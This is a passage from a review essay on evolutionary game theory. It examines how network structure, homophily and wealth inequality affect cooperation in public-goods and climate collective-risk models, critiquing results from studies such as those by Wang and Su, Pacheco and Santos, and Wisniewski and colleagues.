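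That conclusion seems too generous. Groups in these networks have at most eight members, so at r = 30 each contributor gets back several times what it contributes, and there is no dilemma. This cannot happen in a donation game, because a donor never gets any of its gift back. The thresholds for real networks suggest the same problem. In a network of 16 tribes in the highlands of New Guinea, evolution favours contributing only when r exceeds a threshold of about 13 to 17, depending on the model's details. The tribes have an average of 7.25 links each, so the average group has 8.25 members, and a typical contributor would profit from its own contribution at values of r well below that threshold. Wang and Su conclude that networks alone cannot fully explain cooperation in such societies.

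### Competition among neighbours

The copying rule can decide whether a network helps cooperation at all. When players compare themselves with a neighbour on a large network where everyone has the same number of links, Wang and Su's condition for cooperation reduces to r > n. This is the same condition as under random mixing, so cooperators gain no advantage from clustering, although they still cluster.

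On the grid, a lone cooperator gets back r in total from its five contributions, but each neighbour it competes with gets 2r/5 from them. Its return is therefore only 3r/5 higher than each neighbour's, which is why it needs r to exceed 8.33. Under weak selection, clustering lowers this threshold to 5, just enough to offset the help that cooperators give their competitors.

Biologists know this problem from the study of relatives. Hamilton suggested that animals which stay near their birthplace would live among kin and so evolve to help their neighbours. In 1992 Peter Taylor showed that in a population divided into patches, the harm of competing with kin can exactly cancel the benefit of living among them, however little individuals move. Perc and colleagues note that such results depend on the updating rule.

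A different rule breaks the tie on networks. Under "death-birth" updating, a random player gives up its strategy regardless of its earnings, and its neighbours compete to replace it, with better earners more likely to succeed. A cooperator then competes with its neighbours' other neighbours, who are typically two steps away. They receive slightly less from its contributions on average and are more likely to live in different surroundings. For large regular networks, the condition becomes

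r > n² / ((n − 2)C + n + 2),

where C is the clustering coefficient. On the square grid, C is zero and the threshold is 25/7, or about 3.57. Under "birth-death" updating, a successful player passes its strategy to a random neighbour, and the threshold goes back to n.

The figures of 3.57 and 3.74 are close but describe different things. The 3.74 comes from Perc's simulations, which used comparison between neighbours, and for that rule the theory gives a threshold of 5. The simulated threshold could fall below 5 because Perc's players respond to average earnings 400 to 1,000 times as strongly as those in Wang and Su's simulations. The two studies also use different criteria for success. One is the survival of some cooperators, and the other is a better-than-chance probability that one cooperator takes over. At weak selection a well-placed cluster has almost no advantage over an exposed one,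 while at strong selection cooperators along a straight border win nearly every comparison. So whether a grid helps people who imitate their neighbours seems to depend heavily on how strongly they respond to earnings.

The simulations of large groups also bear on local competition. Szolnoki and Perc let players copy either their four nearest neighbours, the members of the game they host, or everyone they share a game with. When players added up earnings from all their groups, cooperation survived at the lowest r if they copied only their nearest neighbours. Players then received much of their income from people they were not competing with. (A later section takes up the general question of playing with some people and learning from others.)

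### Triangles

In the death-birth condition, triangles lower the threshold for cooperation by raising the clustering coefficient, C. If players on a square grid are also linked to their four diagonal neighbours, groups grow to nine members, C is 3/7, and the formula gives a threshold of 5.79. With groups of the same size, the threshold would be 7.36 on a regular network without triangles and 9 under random mixing.

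Triangles help here because a player's companions are also one another's companions, so a cooperator's contribution is more likely to reach players who got their strategy from the same source. Wang and Su found the same pattern on "small-world" networks, which start as a ring of local links. Replacing local links with random ones removed triangles and raised the threshold, but the effect was substantial only under death-birth updating. For players who compare themselves with a neighbour on a regular network, the threshold is n with or without triangles.

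This makes it hard to say that clustered friendships generally support cooperation. The claim holds if people drop a habit at random and then look around for a successful one, but it is much weaker if they compare themselves with one friend at a time.

### Players with unequal numbers of links

On most social networks, a few people have far more links than the rest. Santos, Santos and Pacheco studied public-goods games on such networks in 2008. According to Perc and colleagues, the results depended on whether each cooperator contributed a fixed amount to every game or divided a fixed total equally among its games.

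Under the fixed budget, cooperation became viable when r was 0.3 times the average group size, or 1.5 for groups averaging five, compared with about 0.75 times on the square grid. A cooperator with 99 neighbours joins 100 games and puts 1% of its budget into each, while one with four neighbours puts 20% into each of its five games. The highly connected cooperator, or hub, therefore earns only slightly less than a defector in any one game, but it collects income from 100 games. Its income rises further if its neighbours copy it, whereas a hub that defects loses income when its neighbours defect too.

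Unequal links helped much less when cooperators paid a fixed amount per game. Wang and Su also assume a fixed payment per game. In their model of 100-player networks, moderate inequality in links slightly lowered the threshold, while large inequality raised it. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Hubs help mainly when players with more relationships don't pay proportionally more. That is plausible for someone who divides a free afternoon among several clubs, but less so for a firm that pays a full membership fee to each association it joins.

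Cooperation also depends on who connects to whom. According to Perc and colleagues, Rong and Wu found that cooperation suffers when players with many links connect mainly to each other (assortative mixing), and starts at a lower r when they connect to players with few (disassortative mixing). Assortative mixing here is a form of homophily that harms cooperation, though it is based on number of links, not strategy. Duh, Gosak and Perc (2021), in *Public goods games on random hyperbolic graphs with mixing*, used networks with more realistic triangles and communities. They agreed that unequal numbers of links help cooperators, but found that both kinds of mixing hurt them. The harm from assortative mixing therefore looks better established than any benefit from disassortative mixing.

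Inequality in what players receive can have similar effects. Perc gave some players on the square grid a permanently larger share of every public good. Moderate differences lowered the survival threshold from 3.74 to 2.45. Much larger differences lowered it by about as much but left fewer cooperators.

### Communities and the links between them

In these models, cooperation does poorly in an isolated community where everyone knows everyone, because all the members share the same groups. In 2018 Fotouhi and colleagues showed that, in pairwise games, sparse links between such communities can let cooperation spread even if none of the communities would support it alone.

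Wang and Su's formula gives a similar result for public goods. Two separate groups of three, each fully connected, do not favour cooperation at any r. If one link joins a member of the first group to a member of the second, the threshold falls to about 3.1 under death-birth updating. At that value each player gets back only 91 to 95% of what it contributes, so the link supports cooperation even though contributing lowers a player's own payoff. When players instead compare themselves with a neighbour, the threshold is about 6.6. A contributor then gets back roughly twice what it contributes, so the link makes cooperation possible only where there is no longer a dilemma.

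The link between the two communities works by letting players compare them. Within a single community, cooperators and defectors interact with the same players. Two communities can come to differ in how much they cooperate, and players at the link can see that the more cooperative one earns more. The communities must be only partly separated, because players can't compare them without a link, and adding every possible link would merge them into one group.

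Joining stars helps even more, because a single star already favours cooperation. Two large stars with linked hubs need r to exceed 8/3 when players compare themselves with a neighbour, and 20/11 under death-birth updating. With very many stars whose hubs are all linked to one another, the thresholds fall to 2 and 4/3. These are among the lowest values in the literature on fixed networks, but they rely on an unusual structure in which most people have only one link.

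Communities can also diverge because people move. *Sharp thresholds limit the benefit of defector avoidance in cooperation on networks* (Fahimipour, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) models habitat patches where individuals play the snowdrift game and cooperators leave after several bad encounters in a row. When patches were weakly connected, they all ended up with the same mix of cooperators and defectors, and leaving achieved nothing. Above a sharp threshold of connection, some patches became havens where cooperators were the majority. Havens formed more easily when cooperators tolerated more bad encounters before leaving. If they left after the first one, they spread evenly across the patches and no haven formed. The snowdrift game is a milder dilemma than the linear public-goods game, so the result may not carry over, but it shows that avoiding defectors doesn't automatically produce clusters.

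All these results for fixed networks concern games in which each contribution adds the same amount. When each additional contribution adds less than the one before, spatial structure can reduce cooperation, as a later section explains. Many experiments with human players failed to find the benefit of fixed networks that theory seemed to predict, as another section discusses.

### Several kinds of relationship at once

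People have colleagues, relatives and friends, and these circles overlap only partly. Multiplex models represent each kind of relationship as a separate network, or layer, with the same people in every layer. Some include homophily explicitly.

Di Stefano, Scatà and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the Role of Homophily in Human Cooperation*, simulated 1,000 players in pairwise prisoner's dilemmas on a three-layer network, with a few highly connected hubs in each layer. The more alike two players were, the more reliably one responded to a difference in their earnings when deciding whether to copy the other. Cooperation spread faster when players were more alike, and cooperators formed larger groups as it spread.

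Di Stefano and colleagues found that homophily sped up the spread of cooperation, which fits their interpretation of it as a catalyst. Cooperation also spread in the runs with low homophily, on a type of network already known to favour it, so the study doesn't show that homophily can sustain cooperation that would otherwise fail. The mechanism is also unusual, because similarity in this model works much like a reduction in noise and doesn't change who plays with whom. The result therefore isn't evidence that separating dissimilar people promotes contributions to a public good.

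*Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* models homophily by giving each person two traits, one for each layer. In the main version, people play on a layer only with those who have the same trait there. Successful strategies can spread to anyone in the population, but offspring usually inherit their parent's traits along with its strategy, so people who share a trait are more likely to share an ancestor and therefore a strategy. Mutation weakens this link between traits and strategies.

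Earnings from the two layers add up, so one might expect each layer's conditions for cooperation to depend on the other's payoffs. Under weak selection they do not. For a game with payoffs R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for exploiting a cooperator and S for being exploited, selection favours cooperation on a layer if

σR + S > T + σP,

where σ depends on mutation rates and on the number of different values that the layer's trait can take. The more values there are, the higher σ is and the easier it is for cooperation to succeed.

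If the population produces on average one new strategy and one new trait per generation, on the paper's scale of mutation rates, the benefit of cooperating must be 11 times its cost when the trait has two values, 4.3 times when it has ten, and 3.5 times when the number of values is unlimited. In a two-player linear public-goods game, the necessary r falls from 1.83 to 1.63 and then to 1.56. The requirement falls because more values divide the population into smaller circles, whose members are more likely to share a recent ancestor.

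One trait can also restrict another, as when a person's region limits which dialects they are likely to speak. The required ratio depends on how many values are open to a person, so if their first trait leaves open only three of the ten values on the second layer, the ratio rises from 4.3 to about 7.3. In the paper's simulations with stronger selection, earnings on one layer could affect cooperation on the other even when the traits were independent, so the separation between layers results partly from the assumption of weak selection.

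## The view that separation between rich and poor weakens action against a shared risk

When groups form at random and players are selective only about whom they copy, cooperators and defectors play with the same mix of people on average, so clustering cannot help cooperators. Separation may still do harm by cutting people off from useful examples. *Climate policies under wealth inequality* (Vasconcelos, Santos and colleagues, 2014) examines this possibility for rich and poor countries facing a shared risk such as climate change.

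### Two wealth classes and a fixed risk

Their model, which Pacheco and Santos later adapted, places 40 rich and 160 poor players in random groups of six. Homophily restricts only whom players copy. The rich make up a fifth of the players because the wealthiest fifth of countries produce about as much as all the others combined. A rich player starts with 2.5 and a poor one with 0.625. Each cooperator gives a tenth of their starting amount, so the target of 0.3 equals three average contributions.

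Without homophily, groups in the unequal population reached the target more often, at every level of risk, than groups in a population where everyone had the same wealth. When the rich and the poor each copied only their own class, groups generally did worse than in the equal population. Group success in the unequal population was as follows.

| Risk | h = 0 | h = 0.7 | h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 8% | 0.2% |
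| 30% | 92% | 80% | 21% |

Up to h = 0.5, the outcome was much the same as with no homophily. Above that, contributions from the poor collapsed. At a risk of 20%, the rich then stopped contributing too, but at 30% they continued without the poor. Vasconcelos (2016), in *Emergence and Self-organization of Cooperation*, relates the smaller effort of the poor to what economists call the exploitation of the big by the small, and adds that segregation makes it worse.

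Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that countries must avoid homophily, though they think some copying between rich and poor is enough. That seems too optimistic when the risk is 20%, because h = 0.7 already reduced success to 8%. In some climate models, however, homophily can help. *Homophily and wealth inequality shape mitigation behavior in coupled social-climate models* (2025) reports that it can prevent a catastrophe if the environment starts in a poor state.

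### Letting the risk respond to success

A fixed risk is an awkward assumption because people tend to worry less about a problem when they see it being solved. In experiments with repeated contributions, groups often give less in the last rounds if they are doing well and more if they are doing badly. Pacheco and Santos therefore kept the same players, endowments and target but made the risk depend on group success.

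Their calculation starts from a given number of rich and poor cooperators, which determines group success. The risk is then

risk = (1 − group success)^σ,

where σ sets how quickly the risk falls as success rises. In the main results σ is 0.5, so the risk is 100% if every group fails, about 71% if half succeed and 40% if 84% succeed.

The risk in turn determines the average earnings that players compare when they decide whether to copy. h affects only this copying, and groups are still formed at random even at h = 1. With a probability of one in 200, a player picks a strategy at random instead.

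There are 6,601 possible combinations of rich and poor cooperators. Pacheco and Santos calculated how much time the population spends in each in the long run, then averaged group success across all of them, weighted by that time.

With no homophily (h = 0), average success is about 84%, and the population spends most of its time near a state where 83% of the rich and 78% of the poor contribute. At h = 0.5, success is less than 1% higher, which Pacheco and Santos attribute to the rich influencing one another more effectively. Success then declines by 25% as h rises to 1, where the rich still contribute but only about a quarter of the poor do.

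The 25% appears to be a proportional fall, from about 85% to about 64%. If all 40 rich countries and 40 of the 160 poor ones contribute, about 65% of random groups reach the target. Most of the groups that fail have few or no rich members. About a quarter of all groups contain no rich country and need five of their six members to contribute, which almost never happens when only a quarter of poor countries do.

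### Why the poor stop contributing

The payoffs explain much of this. A contribution costs a tenth of a player's endowment, and it protects the endowment only if it is decisive, meaning that the group would otherwise have missed the target. Within either class, cooperators therefore earn more than defectors when

risk × chance of being decisive > 1/10.

The condition is the same for both classes, but their chances of being decisive differ. With a poor player's contribution counted as one unit, a rich player's is four units and the group needs five. A poor player is decisive only if the other five members give exactly four units, either from one rich contributor and no poor ones or from four poor contributors and no rich ones. A rich player is decisive if the others give between one and four units.

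In random groups, a poor player's chance of being decisive never exceeds about 41%, whatever share of the population contributes, so contributing can raise a poor player's expected payoff only if the risk is above about 24%. This explains the collapse at a fixed risk of 20%. Once the poor stop contributing, a rich player is decisive only when exactly one other member is a rich contributor. The chance of that also peaks at about 41%, so contributing no longer raises a rich player's expected payoff either.

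At a fixed risk of 30%, contributing is worthwhile only for a player who has at least a one-in-three chance of being decisive. If all the rich contribute, the poor have that chance only while fewer than about 5% of the poor contribute. But the rich can keep one another contributing without the poor, provided that about half of the rich already contribute.

The high contributions of the poor when the classes mix still need explaining. In Pacheco and Santos's results for h = 0, a poor country has about a 16% chance of being decisive. Multiplying this by a risk of about 40% gives roughly 0.06, which is below the required 0.1. Poor cooperators therefore earn slightly less than poor defectors, even in the mixed population, where most of the poor cooperate.

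Poor countries cooperate because they copy rich ones. Players compare total earnings, which depend far more on wealth than on strategy. If a poor defector and a rich cooperator are both in groups that reach the target, the defector has 0.625 and the cooperator has 2.25. Under the copying rule, a defector that compares itself with the cooperator adopts the cooperator's strategy with a probability of more than 99%. In the reverse comparison, the probability of copying is less than 1%.

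In the model by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the poor affect the rich mainly through the game itself, because a rich contribution alone leaves a group 0.05 short of its target and is wasted unless somebody else gives too. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the influence as mutual and write that the rich imitate the poor more often than the poor imitate the rich. The rich do look at the poor about 80% of the time, while the poor look at the rich about 20% of the time, but with the model's payoffs the rich hardly ever copy the poor they look at.

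This also explains why moderate homophily does little damage when the risk responds to success. At h = 0.7, a poor country still looks to a rich one about 7% of the time, and nearly always copies it. When it looks to another poor country, their earnings differ so little that it copies about half the time. Occasionally copying rich countries is therefore enough to outweigh a slight disadvantage in earnings.

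The case for mixing therefore depends on a questionable comparison, in which poor countries credit the strategy of rich countries with results that come mostly from being rich. If governments instead judged a policy by how well it had served countries like their own, rich countries would influence them much less. If governments compared earnings relative to endowments, rich countries, which look mostly to poor ones, would probably follow poor countries more than lead them.

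The poor as a class nevertheless gain from following the rich. In Pacheco and Santos's model, an average poor country ends up with roughly 85% of its endowment without homophily (h = 0) and 72% with full separation (h = 1). Each poor country would do slightly better by defecting while the others contributed, but all of them lose when most defect. Copying the rich gets the poor out of this dilemma largely regardless of their own incentives, but they return to it when the classes are fully separated.

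### What a changing risk alters

With a changing risk, homophily weakens cooperation without destroying it, because the risk rises when contributions fall. At h = 1, as the poor contribute less, group success drops to about 64% and the risk rises to about 60%. At that risk, poor players do better by contributing until slightly more than a fifth of them do. Random changes of strategy raise that share slightly, to about the quarter that Pacheco and Santos report.

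A changing risk also makes it easier to recover from a state where nobody contributes. The risk is close to 100% when nobody contributes, so a rich player gains from contributing once about 3% of the poor do. With the risk fixed at 20%, a rich player gains only once about 16% of the poor contribute.

The same payoff condition implies that if the risk were fixed at 60%, roughly as many of the poor would contribute at h = 1 as in Pacheco and Santos's results. A high risk protects cooperation when contributions are low. This makes it hard to accept Pacheco and Santos's broader description of the earlier work, that homophily reduced cooperation even at high risk. Vasconcelos and colleagues looked most closely at risks of 20% and 30%, which are low by comparison.

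Pacheco and Santos also write that the population spends most of its time where the perceived risk is below 10%, and they find it striking that countries cooperate there. Their formula instead gives a risk of 40% when σ is 0.5 and the success rate is 84%. At a risk of 10%, contributing would be worthwhile only for a player who was certain to be decisive, so the model gives little reason to expect widespread cooperation from countries that perceive so little risk.

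Several of the results depend on the assumed link between risk and success. A higher σ makes the risk fall faster as groups succeed, which lowers average success. With σ at 1, a success rate of 84% would leave a risk of only 16%, and contributing would be worthwhile only for players with more than a 60% chance of being decisive. Pacheco and Santos let σ differ between the classes and found that almost all of the effect came from the value for the rich. This fits the explanation above, since the poor mostly follow the rich when the classes mix.

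They also tested a kind of fatalism, in which players treat the risk as zero once group success falls below a cut-off, because contributing no longer seems worthwhile. Success held steady for cut-offs up to 60% with no homophily, but fell to zero at a cut-off of only 25% with full homophily. Separation looks much more dangerous when players can become fatalistic, probably because the poor in a population that falls below the cut-off no longer have the example of the rich to lead them back to contributing.

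Pacheco and Santos say there are no data on how perceived risk changes with cooperation, apart from what one would expect at very low and very high levels. They argue that σ is probably below 1 today because climate summits and appeals from governments have made countries aware of the danger. That is a reason to think awareness is high, but it gives little indication of how fast awareness would fade if policies began to work.

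Other assumptions seem to matter less. The main pattern in Pacheco and Santos's model held when they changed the population size and how much more the rich pay. Vasconcelos and colleagues got similar results when rich and poor cooperators gave equal amounts. Both studies rely on small groups, however. Pacheco and Santos expect no good outcome from a single negotiation among some 200 countries and recommend agreements among a few at a time.

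### Countries that contribute whatever happens

Both studies suggest remedying homophily with a few players who always contribute and never copy anyone. Vasconcelos and colleagues, who call these players "obstinate" cooperators, made either 10% of the rich or 10% of the poor obstinate at h = 1 and a fixed risk of 20%. The two obstinate groups give the same total, since four rich contributions are worth sixteen poor ones.

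Obstinate cooperators among the rich raised group success from 0.4% to 22%, and obstinate cooperators among the poor raised it to 58%. (The starting figure differs from the 0.2% above because players in this test respond more strongly to earnings.) Obstinate defectors lowered group success, and Vasconcelos and colleagues single out rich defectors as important.

In Pacheco and Santos's model, unconditional contributors help much more when homophily (h) is high. When 10% of each class contributed unconditionally, group success rose by about 4% at h = 0 and about 40% at h = 1. These must again be proportional changes, because a rise of 40 percentage points at h = 1 would mean that practically every group succeeded. A proportional rise takes success at h = 1 from about 64% to about 89%, which is higher than without homophily.

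Nearly all of the improvement at h = 1 comes from the poor. The number of poor cooperators rises from about 40 to about 135, although only 16 of them cooperate unconditionally. The other poor countries copy them. When most of the poor contribute, a poor cooperator earns only about 0.04 less than a poor defector. A defector that looks at a cooperator therefore copies it about 47% of the time, and a cooperator that looks at a defector copies it about 53% of the time. The 16 unconditional cooperators offset this small difference because others can copy them but they never switch to defecting.

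With homophily, rich countries that contribute unconditionally add little at first, because most rich countries already contribute and poor countries no longer imitate them. These unconditional rich contributors begin to matter when more than 10% of countries in both classes contribute unconditionally. Without homophily, the effects of unconditional rich and poor contributors add up, and the rich ones also lead more poor countries to contribute.

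This remedy looks promising for a divided world because it works within the class that has stopped contributing and needs no contact between classes. But it depends on poor countries responding only weakly to small differences in earnings, since fewer would follow the unconditional cooperators if they avoided even slight losses. The remedy also requires some of the poorest players to accept a loss indefinitely, and neither model includes a reason for them to agree.

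### Learners who copy nobody

If the advantage of mixing comes from copying across classes, it should disappear when players learn only from their own experience. Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2022) simulated such a population in *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality and Diversity in Individual Risk*. Their agents are reinforcement learners, programs that become more likely to repeat an action the higher its past payoffs. Each keeps one score for contributing and another for defecting. After every game, it adds its payoff to the score of the action it took, and older results gradually count for less.

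The two classes, their endowments and the target for a group of six are the same as before. If a group fails, its members face a given risk of losing 70% of what they have left. Payoffs measure proportional changes in wealth, so losing a tenth of their endowment lowers the payoffs of rich and poor agents equally.

Inequality lowered group success at every level of risk tested in Merhej and colleagues' simulations, whereas it raised success in Vasconcelos and colleagues' model as long as the classes copied each other. Merhej and colleagues attribute the difference to the absence of peer influence. Their simulations do not vary homophily, so they don't test its effect directly. But agents who never see anyone else's results are at least as cut off from the example of the rich as the poor are at h = 1. The outcome therefore fits the explanation that inequality helped in Vasconcelos and colleagues'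 model because agents copied each other.

The unequal population collected about as much money as the equal one but failed up to twice as often, because the money was poorly distributed among groups. One rich agent's contribution covers 83% of the target and a poor agent's about 20%, so groups with several rich members often collect more than they need. At a risk of 30%, groups with only poor agents, about a quarter of the total, missed the target 95.5% of the time. These failures alone lowered the population's success rate by about 24 percentage points. At high levels of risk, failures also widened the initial inequality, because the poor lost a larger share of their wealth than the rich.

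In *Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners under Wealth Inequality and Collective Risks*, Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2021) compared what such agents learn with the best stable outcome available if all members of a wealth class behave alike. The agents never quite reached that outcome at any risk tested. Part of the failure may therefore come from how they learn, and more capable players might do better with the same payoffs. In *Inequality can prevent cooperation in a minimal differential game for climate mitigation*, Bach, Tafreshi and Akçay (2026) report that inequality can also prevent cooperation in a different kind of climate game.

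Inequality lowered success in small groups but raised it in large ones, where a few rich players could contribute most of what was needed. At a risk of 30%, success in the equal population fell from 85% in pairs to about 40% in groups of twenty, because more players had to coordinate. In the unequal population, it stayed near 50%. Coordination became harder there too as groups grew, but larger groups were more likely to include someone rich. More than 60% of pairs were entirely poor, compared with about 11% of groups of ten.

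The rich contributed more often than the poor in all of these models. People may behave differently, since poorer players gave more than their fair share in the experiment reported in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*.

Merhej and colleagues also studied disagreement about the risk itself, in a population with equal wealth. Half of the agents learned as if the risk were higher than it was, and the other half as if it were lower by the same amount. A gap of 10 percentage points on either side made little difference unless the true risk was very low. At a true risk of 10%, the more worried agents contributed about 45% of the time and the less worried ones about 3%. At a true risk of 50%, contributions and group success fell steadily as disagreement widened, even though the average belief was correct.

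When groups formed at random, the worried and less worried halves of the population ended up with about the same wealth. The worried agents contributed more but suffered slightly fewer disasters. Merhej and colleagues then made agents more likely to play with others who perceived the risk as they did, a form of homophily that the models of rich and poor countries leave out. Each half contributed about as often as before, but the less worried agents missed the target more often and lost more of their wealth, while the worried agents kept more of theirs.

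## The view that a separated group can act when the rest will not

In the collective-risk models, the poor contributed less once they could no longer copy the rich. Separation might have a different effect on a class that would act on its own but is discouraged by contact with a less willing one. This argument comes from a disagreement between two climate models that share nearly the same assumptions about people but lead to different conclusions about homophily.

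### Two models of rich and poor

Menard, Bury, Bauch and Anand published the first model in 2021, in *When conflicts get heated, so does the planet*. In the model, rich and poor people decide whether to pay for changes that limit warming, called mitigation, and their decisions affect a simulated climate. More homophily slowed the spread of mitigation between the classes and raised the peak global temperature by as much as 0.7°C, according to the University of Guelph's *When Group Conflicts Heat Up, So Does Earth* (2021). Imitation and social norms led both classes to mitigate more readily when there was no homophily.

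When the poor were highly dissatisfied with the efforts of the rich, they never took up mitigation. When their dissatisfaction was low, they were willing to act because climate change hit them harder, and the rich lagged behind. Menard and colleagues therefore recommend more contact between the classes and measures to reduce resentment, such as redistributing carbon tax revenue.

Wisniewski and colleagues kept most of these social equations but replaced the climate model with a simpler forest model from Shu and Fu's *Determinants of successful mitigation in coupled social-climate dynamics* (2023). The forest grows faster when more people mitigate, and bare ground is up to 5°C hotter than full forest. In the published version, *Homophily and wealth inequality shape mitigation behavior in coupled social-climate models* (April 2026), homophily sometimes causes the harm that Menard and colleagues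 found and sometimes saves the forest.

### How homophily enters the payoffs

Mitigators are the cooperators in this model. Write x for the share of a person's own class that mitigates and z for the share of the other class. The payoffs are

−α + f/2 + δ[x + (1 − h)z] for a mitigator, and

−f/2 + δ[(1 − x) + (1 − h)(1 − z)] for a non-mitigator.

Here α is the cost of mitigating, f is the perceived cost of warming, and δ is the strength of social norms, which is normally 1. Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives a person's gain from mitigating:

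f − α + (2x − 1) + (1 − h)(2z − 1).

The last two terms represent the influence of social norms. Each is positive if most of the corresponding class mitigates and negative if most of it does not. At h = 1, only a person's own class counts.

The main simulations begin with 80% of the poor and 10% of the rich mitigating. At these levels, the poor contribute +0.6 to the norm term and the rich contribute −0.8.

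| Homophily | Norm term for the poor | Norm term for the rich |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| h = 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| h = 1 | +0.6 | −0.8 |

Without homophily, everyone feels slight pressure not to mitigate. With full homophily, the poor feel considerable pressure to mitigate, and the rich feel even stronger pressure not to. The pressure on the poor changes direction at a homophily of h = 0.25.

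Homophily also reduces comparisons between the classes to 1 − h times the rate within a class. The payoffs here leave out a person's wealth, unlike those in Pacheco and Santos's model, so the rich do not attract imitators merely by being rich.

The perceived cost f depends on how much warming people expect, which they project from the forest lost over the past ten years. It reaches half its maximum when the projected warming equals a critical temperature, the amount of warming people tolerate before they become alarmed. With a critical temperature of 1.5°C, this happens when forest cover falls by 20 percentage points in ten years. If forest cover is steady, even at zero, f drops to about 1% of its maximum.

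The poor also bear an extra cost when they mitigate, which represents their dissatisfaction. This cost rises as more of the rich decline to mitigate and as the income gap widens.

### When homophily harms the forest and when it helps

In the first case, conditions favour mitigation, with a maximum perceived cost of warming of 6 and a maximum cost of dissatisfaction of 1. Forest cover after 200 years was about 80% across a wide range of temperatures without homophily, but about 50% across most of the range with full homophily. Wisniewski and colleagues report that nearly all the poor mitigated either way, but the rich joined them only when the classes were in contact.

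In the second case, the maximum perceived cost of warming was only 4 and the maximum cost of dissatisfaction was 10. Full homophily now left more forest standing, mainly where people tolerated more than 1°C of warming before becoming alarmed. In one run, half of each class mitigated at the start and the maximum cost of dissatisfaction was 5. Without homophily, the poor followed the rich into inaction and the forest died. With full homophily, the poor reportedly kept mitigating without the rich, and forest cover settled at about 45%.

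Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that contact between rich and poor leads them to agree, usually on whatever the rich prefer. Separation lets them disagree, which is better for the forest than if both agreed to do nothing, but worse than if both agreed to act.

To see why, suppose all the poor mitigate and none of the rich do. At h = 0, the two norm terms cancel out, so people gain from mitigating only if f exceeds α. The rich start to mitigate too if f exceeds α for both classes, and the poor stop if it does for neither. At h = 1, the norm term is +1 for the poor and −1 for the rich, so neither class changes its behavior as long as f and α differ by less than 1. The forest then benefits from the efforts of the poor alone, whether f is larger or smaller than α.

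So the two models disagree less than their main results suggest. Separation does harm if contact would have persuaded the reluctant class, but it helps if contact would have discouraged the willing one. It is hard to know which is more likely in practice.

### What an echo chamber protects

In the second case, the echo chamber protects a group's habit from outside influence, but the payoffs suggest that the habit need not serve the group's interests. In the example, separation makes a difference for the poor only when α exceeds f, which means that mitigating costs them more than they gain from it, not counting the approval of their own class.

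Norms turn the decision partly into a coordination game, in which the best choice is to do what most others do. In Shu and Fu's one-population model, everyone mitigating and nobody mitigating are both stable for most parameter values, with an unstable threshold between them. When the forest is steady, the threshold is about 54% mitigators if the critical temperature is 0.5°C, and about 97% if it is 1.5°C. Wisniewski and colleagues' results without homophily closely resemble this model's, since contact between the two classes makes them behave like one population.

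A fully separated class has its own threshold, which follows from setting the gain from mitigating to zero:

x = (1 + α − f)/2.

If mitigating costs 0.5 more than f, a class in which 80% already mitigate will move towards full mitigation, but one that starts at 70% will stop mitigating. By the same formula, if f exceeds the cost by 0.5, a separated class with fewer than 25% mitigators stays inactive even though mitigating would be worth the cost. Isolation can therefore help a group only if a substantial share of its members already act.

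Norms also keep free-riding in check here. In the linear public-goods game, a separated class that mixes freely within itself moves towards defection. Wisniewski and colleagues' model avoids this because approval grows with the number of mitigators and f rewards each mitigator personally. They interpret f as including the psychological burden of doing nothing and the health benefits of changed behaviour. Material damage from climate change falls on mitigators and non-mitigators alike, so it gives nobody a reason to mitigate.

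Norms can also delay action in a group where few people have begun to act. Bury, Bauch and Anand (2019), in *Charting pathways to climate change mitigation in a coupled socio-climate model*, developed the social equations that both later models build on. In their simulations, 5% of people mitigated at the start, and stronger norms delayed the spread of mitigation for decades, even when rising temperatures justified immediate change. By the time mitigation became common, the perceived cost of warming was so large that norms did little to speed up the spread of mitigation.

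As Wisniewski and colleagues measure homophily, raising h weakens norms overall as well as separating the classes. At h = 0 the two classes have a combined weight of 2 in the norm term, while at h = 1 a person's own class has a weight of 1 and the other class has none. If 5% of each class mitigates, the norm term is −1.8 at h = 0 and −0.9 at h = 1, even though the classes behave identically and separating them shields nobody. Some of the benefit of homophily under unfavourable conditions could come from this weaker pressure. A cleaner test would keep the total weight of norms constant while shifting it from one class to the other.

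### Counting classes instead of people

In the main simulations, a quarter of the population is rich. At h = 0, each rich person has three times the influence of a poor one, so the rich as a group have as much influence as the poor.

In the example where 80% of the poor and 10% of the rich mitigate, 62.5% of people mitigate overall, yet the norm term at h = 0 is negative. If norms followed the majority of individuals, full contact would put everyone, including the rich, under pressure to mitigate. The poor would still feel somewhat more support in isolation, but the case for separation would look much weaker.

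Wisniewski and colleagues defend the influence of the rich by pointing out that many small nations follow the lead of global powers. That seems reasonable for diplomacy but less obvious for neighbours deciding whether to insulate their houses. The willing group therefore needs shielding only if it is a minority or if the reluctant group has influence out of proportion to its numbers.

They also varied the size of the rich class. When it made up less than about 10% of the population, forest cover ended at about 60% at every level of homophily. With a larger rich class, the outcome depended on whether homophily exceeded a threshold, and cover varied between about 30% and 70%. The threshold rose with the size of the rich class, which Wisniewski and colleagues take to mean that the poor need more insulation from a larger group. In their equations, however, class size directly affects only the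 total effort that reaches the forest, not norms or copying, so its effect on behaviour must be indirect, for example through the state of the forest.

Research on how useful practices spread offers some independent support for shielding. In *Minority-group incubators and majority-group reservoirs support the diffusion of climate change adaptations*, Turner, Singleton and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 people, 50 of them in a minority group. At the start, either one person or one in each group knew a practice that benefits whoever uses it. A possible real example is managing mangroves to protect against rising seas, which some South Pacific islanders already know about.

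People chose a teacher from their own group with probability (1 + h)/2, and within the chosen group they were more likely to learn from someone using the better practice. When the practice started in the minority, it reached everyone in up to about 70% of runs. When it started only in the majority, it did much worse, and with many combinations of homophily it never reached everyone. A moderate preference for one's own group helped because minority members paid more attention to the few people around them who had the practice. Once the practice had spread to the majority, homophily there helped preserve it, even if the minority lost it.

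This differs from Wisniewski and colleagues' echo chamber in two ways. The practice leaves each user better off, so nobody is tempted to free-ride. The minority also has to pass the practice on to the other group, which it cannot do if each group learns only from its own members.

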